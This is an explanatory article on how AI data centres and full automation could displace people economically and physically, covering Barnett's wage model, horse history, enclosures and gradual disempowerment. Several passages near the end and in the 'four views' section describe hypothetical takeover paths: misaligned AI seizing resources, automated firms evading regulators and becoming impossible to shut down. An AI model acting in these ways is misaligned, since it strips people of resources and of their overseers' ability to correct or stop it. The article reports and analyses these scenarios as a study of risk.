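# How AI infrastructure and robots could displace people from work and land

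## What displacement by AI and robots means

Displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) and robots means that people lose income when machines take over their work, or lose homes, land, power or water when someone else wants these for the machines. AI infrastructure includes data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, and the chip plants, power stations, transmission lines and cooling systems that serve them. Displacement already happens on a small scale around such sites, but most of the economic theory on the subject concerns a possible future of full automation, in which machines can do every task that earns a person money, including physical work.

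Lisa Helphanstine, a widow, is already facing displacement from Meadowland Village, a mobile home park near Maysville, Kentucky. When a reporter visited for WVXU's *Data center near Maysville sparks debate about land use* (2026), she had boxes of belongings ready in her trailer because the owners had agreed to sell the park to make room for a data centre. Residents must leave by 29 January 2027. The offer towards their costs is $50,000, but according to LEX 18's *Residents at Meadowland Village face displacement*, they receive the money only after they have moved.

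The other household is imaginary and set some decades in the future. No landlord is trying to evict it, and both adults have jobs, but computing hardware has taken up so much land that food and rent cost more than their two wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes a future of this kind. (In that essay, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means technology that can substitute for human workers in every task.) The scenario extends to the land of the whole solar system, and its author concedes that it may seem very speculative.

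### Physical and economic displacement

Helphanstine faces physical displacement, which is the loss of a home, land, power, water or liveable surroundings to another use. Economic displacement is the loss of income from work, and with it the ability to buy what one needs. The imaginary household still receives wages, but it has lost income in real terms because those wages no longer buy enough.

The terms "physical displacement" and "economic displacement" are older than the debate about AI. Under the World Bank's *ESS5* (2018), a standard for development projects that take land or restrict its use, physical displacement means relocation or the loss of residential land or shelter. Economic displacement means the loss of land or other assets, or of access to them, where this deprives people of their livelihood. Discussions of AI and robots use both terms more broadly. A translator whose clients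 switch to software has lost no land and falls outside the bank's definition, yet she is the standard example of what people fear from AI. Physical displacement can also include a family that keeps its house but loses its water supply, since the family has lost part of what made the place habitable.

Either kind of displacement can happen without the other. The sale of Meadowland Village does not depend on AI taking anyone's job, and the head of the county government hopes the data centre will bring at least 400 jobs, WVXU reported. The translator may stay in her home, living on savings or a partner's pay. Both kinds can also happen at once, as when a tenant farmer loses house and fields in one sale, or one can follow the other, as when someone without wages falls behind on the rent.

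It also matters whether people can refuse. The World Bank calls resettlement involuntary when the people affected have no right to refuse the land acquisition that displaces them. Ida Huddleston's family could refuse because they own their farm, roughly 1,200 acres in the same county as Meadowland Village. Fortune (2026) reported that they rejected $26 million for about half of it. The residents of Meadowland Village may own their trailers, but they rent the land, so the decision to sell was their landlord's.

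### The chain from machine labour to lost homes

The fear that AI could displace people on a large scale rests on a sequence of causes:

1. Machines substitute for labour, so employers need fewer people or will pay them less.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of the machines.
3. Spending shifts towards what machines need, such as chips, electricity and building sites.
4. Land and energy prices rise, because supply cannot keep up.
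5. People move somewhere cheaper, go without, or depend on transfers, meaning money or goods that they receive from the state or from private owners without working for them.

In a set of slides, the economist Anton Korinek (2021) argued that if AI can replace workers, the cost of using the machines determines the wage, which may be too low to live on. Output still rises. In the short run, the gains go to people with scarce skills and those who already own capital. In the long run, they go to the owners of land and energy, which he names as the main inputs that nobody can reproduce.

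Machines have long substituted for people, but only in particular tasks. They took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes, and people moved into other work. Pay rose over the long run. The median American's income was about 50% higher in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, according to the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Substitution across all tasks at once, with no other work left to move into, is conjecture.

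The shift of income to machine owners is also largely conjecture at the scale the chain requires. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at about 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. A large transfer of income from workers to owners would lower that share, but workers in a single occupation could lose most of their income without changing it much.

Spending on what machines need is already visible in electricity use. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030, according to Van de Graaf (2025) in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*. But this is growth in one industry, and the economy as a whole has not turned away from human customers. Consumer spending still makes up around 70% of US output, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

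Pressure on land and energy is local so far. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and those in northern Virginia use about a quarter of the state's. These shares show strain on the supply, but not by themselves how much more households pay. Van de Graaf finds that land is rarely the limiting factor when companies choose a site, since cheap power, water and fast network connections matter more. The idea that computing could cause a worldwide land shortage is a conjecture about a much larger build-out than today's.

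People have been observed moving out of places like Meadowland Village, but the earlier steps in the chain did not cause those moves. The residents had to leave because a company with money to invest wanted a site and the landlord was willing to sell. Such evictions are evidence that AI infrastructure can push people off land, but not that AI has lowered wages, so they don't support the whole chain.

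### Five ideas from economics

The conjectural links lean on a handful of economic concepts, all of them older than computers.

In a competitive market, a worker earns about the value of the output that one more worker would add, called the value of the marginal product. If a bakery with four bakers earns $800 a day after paying for flour and fuel, and a fifth baker would raise this to $950, the value of her marginal product is $150. An owner who pays her more than that loses money on her, and one who pays less loses her to another bakery. But if a machine that can do the same work rents for $40 a day, no owner has a commercial reason to pay her more than $40. This example illustrates Korinek's point about the cost of machines. Actual labour markets depart from the model, since minimum wages can hold pay up and employers with few rivals can hold it down, but nearly all the arguments about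 AI and wages start from it.

Land rent is the payment that land earns because it is scarce, apart from anything built on it. Suppose an acre yields crops worth $1,000 a year and costs $800 to farm, including the farmer's own living. Farmers competing for it will bid the rent up to about $200. If several data centre companies could each make $5,000 a year from the same acre before rent, their bids would push the rent towards $5,000 and the farmers would be outbid. A higher price for bread draws more bakers into the trade, but a higher rent does not create more land, because land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase. A county can rezone farmland for industry, but this reduces the land available for farming.

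The Huddleston farm illustrates opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. By keeping the land, the family gave up $26 million, or about $43,000 an acre if half the farm means 600 acres. The offer made keeping the land far more expensive, even though the family paid nobody. Some owners will bear such a cost to keep a home, but the chain assumes that most owners, most of the time, will not.

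Comparative advantage is opportunity cost applied to the question of who should do which job. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing that task than others would, even if the others do it better. Noahpinion offers an example with a doctor. A certain amount of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, produces $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the appointment. Add the assumption that she would produce $20 as an engineer, and the two possible arrangements compare as follows:

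| Arrangement | Medicine | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, human as engineer | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| Human as doctor, AI as engineer | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

For each dollar of medicine the AI provides, it gives up two dollars of engineering, while the human gives up ten cents. The human therefore keeps the medical appointment, even though the AI is five times better at it. This result depends on the AI's compute being unable to do both jobs in the same hour. Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that it doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

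The most important wage level is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive. If food, shelter and fuel cost $30 a day, a worker who earns $40 is above that level. If competition for land and energy raises the cost of those necessities to $55, her wage is below subsistence even though no employer has cut it. Cheap machine labour could have the same result by lowering her wage to $20 while necessities still cost $30. But automation might also make necessities cheaper, and if they cost $10 a day, a wage of $20 would be enough. A forecast of wages in dollars is therefore of little use without a forecast of food and housing prices. People whose wages are below subsistence can still survive if they have savings, property or transfers to live on.

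### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Displacement happens to particular households, while Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment that affect people as a whole. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, even though the economy around them is rich.

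Suppose people control $90 trillion of a $100 trillion economy today, and $200 trillion of a $10,000 trillion economy a century later. They control more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 2%. If the prices of food, housing and energy have held steady, this is relative disempowerment and nobody need go hungry. If those prices have risen tenfold, because whoever controls the other 98% wants the same land and energy, then $200 trillion buys less than a quarter of the necessities that $90 trillion used to buy. For many people that could mean absolute disempowerment. Whether disempowerment is relative or absolute therefore depends heavily on the price of fixed factors such as land.

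Labour's share of income can differ from the share that people control. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers become able to do all economically valuable work. Wages end up higher on average than before, but labour's share of income tends to zero as compute expands. Whether people are then disempowered in the relative sense depends on who owns the compute. If ownership is broad, or the state taxes the owners and distributes the money, people could still direct much of the economy using income that doesn't come from work.

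### Four views of the outcome

Writers disagree about what, if anything, would take land and income away from people. In the Epoch AI essay's view, ordinary buying and selling is enough, because wages fall while AI's demand for scarce land and energy raises the cost of living above them. Kulveit and colleagues expect economies and states to stop serving people once they no longer need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. Those who worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, think such a system could seize the resources without paying for them or waiting for markets or governments to change. Noahpinion and Restrepo hold that people can keep paid work, because compute used for one task is unavailable for another and human labour saves some of it, though Restrepo has more reservations about labour's share of income.

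## The view that AI will outbid people for land and energy

The imaginary household whose two wages no longer cover food and rent comes from an Epoch AI essay by Matthew Barnett. Barnett argues that workers' pay depends partly on how much land, energy and equipment each worker has to use. AI could add workers almost without limit, while the supply of land would stay the same.

### How extra workers lower the wage

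Barnett starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy's output depends on its inputs:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, roads and machines, and W is land. A is technology, meaning how much output the same inputs yield. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, each exponent equals its input's share of income, so if a is 0.6, labour receives 60% of output.

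The wage equals the output that one more worker would add. Barnett finds it by taking the derivative of Y with respect to L, which is the rate at which output rises as labour rises:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c = aY/L

Since a is less than 1, the exponent a−1 is negative, so the wage falls as the labor supply, L, grows if everything else stays the same. Barnett counts each AI worker as an addition to L because AGI can fully substitute for a person.

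In the short run, capital may be the bottleneck. Barnett notes that doubling the American railway network would require long planning and slow permitting, whereas the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. If a is 0.6 and L grows 1,000-fold while K and W stay the same, the wage drops to about a sixteenth of its original level. But he calls this version of the argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AI workers would also build infrastructure and do research, which would raise K and A.

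In his main argument, labour and capital therefore grow together. If production needed nothing else, wages would hold steady, because doubling the workers and tools would double output. But production also needs land, which investment cannot increase, so output grows more slowly than the number of workers and each worker earns less.

His precedent is farming before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce, technology improved slowly and growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence. Economists call this kind of economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* warns against assuming that farming societies had already reached that limit. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and large parts of the Great Plains and the Eurasian Steppe were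 grazing land until the last 150 years. The past is therefore better evidence for the downward pressure on wages than for the equilibrium that Barnett's model predicts.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy produces $100 of goods per person per day, with a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. A worker earns $60, the owners of capital receive $30, and the remaining $10 is the rent on one person's equal share of the land. A day's wage would rent six such shares for a day.

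AI and investment now multiply L and K by 1,000, while the number of people stays the same. Output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 500. Labour's share of output is split among 1,000 times as many workers, so the wage halves to $30. Land rent rises in proportion to output, so a plot now costs about $5,000 a day. A day's wage used to rent six plots and now rents six thousandths of one, a 1,000-fold fall.

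If technology then improves so that A doubles, the wage returns to $60. But the rent also doubles, to about $10,000, so the wage covers the rent on the same amount of land as before. The wage divided by the rent equals (a/c) × (W/L), which does not depend on A.

Most of what people buy takes some land to produce, so their cost of living would lie between the price of average goods and the price of land. In this model, the larger land's share of a product's cost, the less of that product the wage buys after L and K grow. The table assumes that land makes up 30% of the cost of food and 10% of the cost of the average good.

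| What the wage buys, compared with the start | After 1,000-fold growth in L and K | After A also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Average goods | about 1/2 | the same |
| Food | about 1/8 | about 1/4 |
| Land | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

It would take a roughly eightfold improvement in A to let the worker buy as much food as before.

The size of these effects depends on how easily producers can replace land with labour and machines, for instance by building taller or growing vegetables under lamps. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which Barnett's Cobb-Douglas function fixes at 1. With an elasticity of 2, the same growth would cut the wage measured in land about 32-fold instead of 1,000-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would cut the wage a million-fold. Nobody has measured this elasticity for an economy of AI workers, and with this much growth, small differences in it would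 greatly change the result.

The example also assumes that the worker owns no land. A neighbour who does the same job but owns an average plot earns the same $30 wage and also collects $5,000 a day in rent. The model's prediction for people in general therefore depends on who owns the land.

### How long technology can hold wages up

With these exponents, the wage, measured in goods, holds steady as long as technology improves about a tenth as fast as labour and capital grow. If labour and capital doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7% a year. That is fast by historical standards, but Barnett thinks AI might make a rate like that possible for many years. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose, and a large population of AI researchers could speed up innovation again.

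He does not think it can last. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So productivity, A, must eventually stop growing at any steady rate. Once it does, every further addition of AI workers and machines lowers the wage.

This calculation supports the claim that technology has a ceiling, but it doesn't show when an economy would reach it. An economy could stay well short of the ceiling for centuries. Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence within 100 years, but that also requires AI either to use up most of the possible improvements by then or to multiply faster than technology can compensate.

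He also argues that AI would remove a limit on how far wages can fall. In an economy of humans only, when wages drop below subsistence, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and pay eventually recovers. AI workers would prevent that recovery, because their owners can profitably keep adding them as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. The main running cost is energy, and Barnett expects the cost of running an AI to end up below the cost of feeding a person for the same work. He argues that even an AI whose hardware was no more efficient than a brain would produce more per unit of energy, since people tire, lose concentration and forget things.

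Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages crashing below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He does not derive either figure from the model, which contains no dates. Both figures already allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and early distrust of AI in management.

His guesses are also only about wages. He is "broadly optimistic" about human welfare, because people might live comfortably on investments, state support or charity. But he does not rule out people losing their property through expropriation or revolution, in which case low wages would leave them with nothing to live on.

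Other writers reach a similar conclusion without a production function. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* points out that a farmer is not very productive without land, seeds and a tractor, and that an AI system could come to use all of these better than any human farmer. Investors looking for the best return would then put the land and the tractor under AI control. *Humans vs AI* (2025) cites the economic writer Fred Harrison, who warns that AI is about to raise the cost of land, energy and water while most wages stagnate or fall. Barnett is more hopeful than Harrison about the near term and thinks technology could keep wages up for years after AGI arrives.

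### Horses after the motor vehicle

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, and writers on AI still argue over the comparison. Engines displaced horses by undercutting them on price. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, wrote that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He wrote that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

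*Learning more from horse employment history* (Tim H, 2025) recounts how new technology repeatedly created more work for horses before the motor vehicle. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times the load it could pull in a cart, yet total demand for horses held steady or grew because people shipped more goods as transport became cheaper. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine then replaced horses in almost every task at once, and by 1960 the US horse population was 85% below its peak.

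Comparative advantage did not protect horses from being replaced by tractors. In Tim H's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of hauling by the horse or 10 by the tractor, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than the horse's daily upkeep costs, the farmer is better off without the horse.

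This story supports the part of Barnett's argument in which a worker's product falls below the cost of keeping the worker alive, but not the part about land. An urban horse ate the produce of about five acres, which could have fed six to eight people, according to a British farmer's estimate in ACCESS (2007). Olmstead and Rhode (2001) calculated in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the cropland feeding American horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. Tractors freed this land because they burned fuel instead of oats. Horses lost their jobs even though the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In Barnett's argument, AI workers would instead make food more expensive.

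Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that people are in a better position than horses were. He argues that engines and horses were near-perfect substitutes because an engine was roughly 100 times better at everything a horse did. AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. When AI's advantage varies by task, a person who takes on one task frees AI for another where its advantage is greater, so more AI raises how much people can produce. Barnett's model leaves this out because it adds AI to L as if it were more of the same labour. Tabarrok adds that people can use new tools, whereas horses could not drive tractors. He also says that the extra income from mechanised farming was spent on goods that horses could not make, while people own the AI systems and can spend the proceeds on each other's services.

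He concedes that none of this guarantees good pay. AI could make the things people produce so plentiful that their price falls more than productivity rises. He would also worry if robots improved quickly while AI's general intelligence stalled, since machines would then resemble human workers more closely without bringing much new technology or income.

Tim H answers that horses had the same protection for a while and lost it. The first petrol tractors were huge machines that could plough but not weed between growing rows. In 1915 a tractor maker promised in a sales booklet that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall of 1924 could weed between rows, and rubber tyres later let tractors haul loads on the road. As late as 1940, most American farms still reported horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% reported a tractor and no horses or mules. But the tractor's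 early weaknesses were gone within a few decades, and AI's present weaknesses may be no more lasting.

In the comments under his essay, Tim H also concedes a weakness in the analogy. The tractor made feed cheaper but not stabling, veterinary care or the farmer's time, whereas AI might reduce nearly all of a person's living costs. Whether people keep their jobs might then depend on where investors put their money. In his toy model, capital can go either into tools for human workers or into robots that work alone. Wages hold up only if the tools improve at least a third as fast as the robots. If robots improve by 10% a year and tools by 1 or 2%, human labour eventually becomes obsolete, even though the model doesn't include land.

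Tabarrok's point makes a large difference to wages measured in goods and a smaller one to wages measured in land. He notes that studies of pay find an elasticity of substitution of just under 2 between more and less skilled workers. Suppose that in the invented economy above, people and AI have equal weight in production and an elasticity of substitution of 2. The same growth then raises the human wage in goods about 16-fold instead of halving it. But land rent still rises about 500-fold, so the wage measured in land falls to about 1/33 of its earlier level. An ordinary worker could then afford far more of almost everything else but struggle to afford a place to live.

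Horses also had no say in whether their owners kept, bred or sold them, and their numbers fell largely because owners bred fewer. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that a party to a trade can count on gaining from it only if it is free to refuse and be left alone. Horses never had that freedom, while people have it to the extent that the law protects their persons and property. But someone strong enough can take land instead of buying it, and the essay notes that one group's respect for another's property may not last. A paper presented at the Hoover Institution goes further, using the collapse in horse numbers to argue that trade is unlikely to protect humanity from superintelligent AI.

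### Sheep, grain and river water

People have lost land, food and water to better-paying uses many times, usually through a mix of price and law. *The Sheep and the System* (2026), an essay on AI and jobs, begins with the English enclosures, in which landowners turned shared fields and commons into private farms, often for sheep. In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More complained that sheep were eating people. Landowners made many of the early enclosures to profit from wool, but they did not have to outbid the villagers for the commons. From the eighteenth century they mostly used acts of Parliament, which could bind neighbours who objected. Many cottagers who had grazed a cow or gathered fuel by custom, without legal title, received no compensation.

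Enclosure probably increased food production in England. People who lost the commons could still find work on growing farms and in growing towns, although wages lagged behind output for decades. Barnett's future would differ because, under full automation, no employer would need the people who had left the land.

In the Highland Clearances, from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, sheep farmers offered Scottish landlords far more rent than the families living in the glens could pay. The landlords ended the families' tenancies and had the courts enforce the evictions. On the Sutherland estate, they moved thousands of people to small plots on the coast. Much as at Meadowland Village, the landlords evicted people because others would pay more for the land, and property law let them do it. Many of the evicted emigrated to Canada and elsewhere, often onto land that other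 peoples then lost. Emigration would not help if AI bid up land everywhere at once. The sheep also met human demand for wool and meat, whereas much of the demand in Barnett's scenario would come from running AI.

Crops left India during famines because buyers elsewhere could pay more. In the famine of 1876–78, merchants kept exporting grain, including wheat for Britain, while millions of people died. Farm labourers lost their earnings when the harvest failed, just as food prices rose sharply, so dealers and foreign customers outbid them for the remaining grain. The colonial government declined to stop the exports because it believed in free trade. This case comes closest of these to Barnett's mechanism, since people starved near food they could not afford. But drought had destroyed their income, and a later harvest could restore it, whereas competition from AI would be permanent. Hunger on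 that scale was avoidable even then, since the same colonial administration had responded to a crop failure in Bihar in 1873–74 by importing rice from Burma, and few people died.

On the Colorado River, the law has mostly kept water from going to the highest bidder. Western American states give priority to whoever first put the water to use, and farms hold many of the oldest claims. City households would pay much more for the water than farmers earn by growing alfalfa with it. But cities can get it only by buying it from a rights holder who agrees to sell, as San Diego's water authority has done under a 2003 agreement with the Imperial Irrigation District. Farm workers hold no such rights, and they can lose work when fields are left fallow, without having had any say in the sale. Barnett's scenario differs because its richer bidders keep growing in number, whereas those on the Colorado are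 human households, which can use only so much water. It is uncertain whether a legislature would defend old claims against Barnett's bidders for generations.

### Solar panels against crops

In *The Limits to AIs*, the chemist Ugo Bardi, who credits Anthropic's AI model Claude as co-writer, bases his argument about competition for land on ecology. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled Paramecium in a flask with the same food, and one of them died out. The result illustrates competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. Bardi argues that this applies to AI systems even if they have no desire to compete, as long as developers copy the designs that perform well and discard the others.

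He thinks AI systems would run mainly on solar power, because sunlight is the most abundant energy source on Earth. People also need sunlight, mainly to grow food, so solar panels and crops would compete for land. He says people risk being "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing biological would survive.

Bardi expects a less extreme outcome, with a boundary between AI and people like the treeline on a mountain. Trees shade out grass in most places, but above a certain altitude they cannot grow, and grass grows there instead. Solar panels work best on flat, sunny, dry land, such as the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They work badly in wet tropical forests, under monsoon clouds and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that roughly 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels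 but decent for people. Because panels and data centres also need minerals, which are finite, he thinks AI systems would put them where the sunlight is strongest.

AI infrastructure would eventually expand into space. A panel orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance continuously receives 1,360 watts per square metre, while the best sites on the ground average about 200 after losses. Shedding waste heat and shielding the electronics from radiation would be hard, but Bardi considers both problems solvable. People would keep the Earth's temperate and polar regions, but few minerals would be left to mine. He expects the human population to be smaller and to live with simpler technology.

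Bardi's biological argument leaves out property and money. Unlike the two species in Gause's flask, a farmer who owns a sunny field can refuse to lease it to a solar company. For panels to replace crops against people's wishes, AI systems or their owners would have to outbid the farmers, change the law or seize the land. Barnett's model describes how they could outbid the farmers, and it also suggests that the treeline would move, because poor land is safe only while better land is cheap. If demand for energy kept growing, desert rents would rise until a cloudy field in Ireland was worth covering too.

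Cheap access to space could limit that rise. Nobody would pay more for a field than it costs to get the same energy from orbit, so the price of launching and maintaining equipment would cap what AI could bid for land on Earth. Barnett's long-run argument applies to space too, since it covers all the land in the solar system. But the cap could protect people on Earth for a long time if it kept rents affordable for them.

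## The view that the economy will stop needing people

In Barnett's future, people lose land and food to richer bidders. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could happen even if nobody bid up the price of land, because companies and governments would no longer depend on people's work, spending and taxes. They call this process gradual disempowerment, and it does not require any AI system to rebel. They also presented it at a machine-learning conference as *Position* (2025), a position paper, which argues for a view and does not report experiments.

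### Why the economy serves people now

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
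4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, since a company can turn money into political influence and political influence into more money.
6. If all the systems drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps the ability to keep themselves alive.

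The paper illustrates the second claim with coffee. A person in a rich country can rely on finding a cup for sale because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay because she too does work that someone values. None of them needs to care about her. Kulveit and colleagues think that most of the protection people enjoy works like this, and that it is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived without it. Even deliberate pressure depends on people's role in the economy. A strike hurts an employer only if the strikers are hard to replace, and a boycott hurts a shop only if the boycotters have money to spend.

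Modern economies nevertheless support many people who neither work nor pay much tax. A reader raised this objection in the comments under *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by one of the paper's authors. Another reader replied that workers care about relatives who can't work, but added that governments have at times used genocide or eugenics against people they saw as a burden. Support for pensioners and children counts against the second claim, because it shows that people will spend heavily on others without expecting a return. It is an imperfect precedent, though, because the people who provide that support have jobs and votes that matter to somebody, and under full automation nobody would have such a job.

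### The incentives to replace people

In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand over work and decisions to AI for several reasons. The most obvious is competition. If an AI system can choose suppliers and set prices faster than a manager, a company that requires a person to approve every decision falls behind its competitors. AI is also easier to scale up, because training an engineer takes years while copying a working system costs only the computing. Regulation adds to AI's advantage, because employers must respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, and they found few comparable costs for AI labour.

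The remaining incentive comes from expectations. A student who thinks AI will be doing her chosen job by the time she qualifies has less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach her. Skilled people then become scarcer, so companies turn to AI sooner. If enough people believe AI will soon be better at an occupation, this could push people out of it before AI is better.

These incentives explain why human labour might disappear, but not who would receive the income afterwards. Critics of the paper focus on that gap.

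### From a smaller share to going without

At first, dividends and state payments could keep households comfortable, and people might hardly notice that more and more of the economy's growth was in computing infrastructure and calculations that no person understands or wants. Kulveit and colleagues consider this relative disempowerment an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends.

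They suggest it could become absolute in several ways. AI could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, as in Barnett's model. Companies could also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, because serving AI pays better. Goods that take a lot of resources to make would become expensive first, and some necessities might later become unavailable. Other things could stay abundant, such as entertainment in virtual worlds or drugs that produce pleasant states of mind.

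Suppose a fertiliser plant costs $100 million a year to keep open, however little fertiliser it makes. With 100 million customers, each has to cover $1. If only a million customers can still pay, each has to cover $100, some of them stop buying, and eventually the plant closes.

The customers in this example drop out because they have become poorer. If their share of the economy shrank only because the economy grew, and they spent as much on food as before, farmers and fertiliser makers would have as much reason to serve them, unless AI companies offered more for the same land, fuel or transport. Supply chains would therefore be neglected mostly because people had lost income or been outbid for resources, although this neglect could make the effects of either much worse.

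People might also keep their money but lose the ability to use it well. Financial markets could move too fast for human investors, and companies could become too complicated for shareholders to judge. The paper compares people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

### A mine and a robot maker

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined the end of this process in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families and its chief executive wants a yacht. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally,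 the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each replacement makes commercial sense, but by the end nothing the company does benefits a person. If most companies were like this, they would form a machine-to-machine economy, in which most buyers and sellers are AI systems or automated firms.

Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

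The loop can grow if each robot produces more steel than it takes to build. In a hypothetical example, a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 30 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then produce 3,000 tonnes, enough for 300 new robots, and those produce enough for 900. The loop can keep growing until it runs short of ore or energy, even if no person ever receives any steel.

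Such an economy would also look healthy in the national accounts. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures spending on finished goods and services, including investment as well as consumer purchases. A new robot that a mine will use for years counts as investment, though the steel in it isn't counted separately. GDP could therefore rise even if people consumed no more than before. It is harder to explain why anyone would pay for investment that never leads to consumption.

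Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately create a loop of companies that served nobody. The first companies must have sold to people and the next ones to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a human customer. He also thinks people should remain the "stockholders of last resort", because a person must have put up the money for the first company, though he isn't certain that this reasoning holds. A loop that served nobody would therefore have to form by accident, and his example is two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. A self-sustaining set of mines and factories would be much harder to create by accident than an absurd price.

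Purposes might also get lost along a long chain of companies. Alexander imagines a hundred layers between a raw material and a human customer, each supplying something slightly different from what the next one wants. If every layer served the next with 99% accuracy, only about 37% of the original purpose would survive. Real companies don't lose purpose at a fixed rate, and a customer who gets the wrong product can stop paying for it. But this corrects the problem only if the customer's money still matters to the companies further up the chain.

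*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), an economist's reply to Alexander, objects that the example leaves out the owner of the iron ore used to make steel. It argues that if people own the ore, the robots can't multiply without the owners' approval, and that any remaining danger would come from unclear property rights. This is a good answer to the two-company loop, because the mine's owner can charge for every tonne or refuse to sell. It is less helpful to people who own no ore, or if the mine's owner has told an AI system to accept the best offer.

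Alexander did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build a whole economy around it. His scenario assumes strong AI and fast growth without a sudden leap in intelligence, and he thought its early years might go well if governments gave every citizen some shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a bleaker ending in 2014, in which civilisation keeps growing but eliminates consciousness because it is inefficient. He called this a "Disneyland with no children", as Kulveit and colleagues recount. Unlike Alexander's economy, which may still include people the machines could serve, Bostrom's has no one left to benefit.

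### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how companies might build such an economy without planning to. In his story, software firms sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Others use robots to build almost anything, given materials, electricity and a site. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it.

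People benefit from this at first, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. But the companies start trading in digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts are little help, since American competition law is based on harm to consumers and prices are low. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen gradually run out, because machines don't need them.

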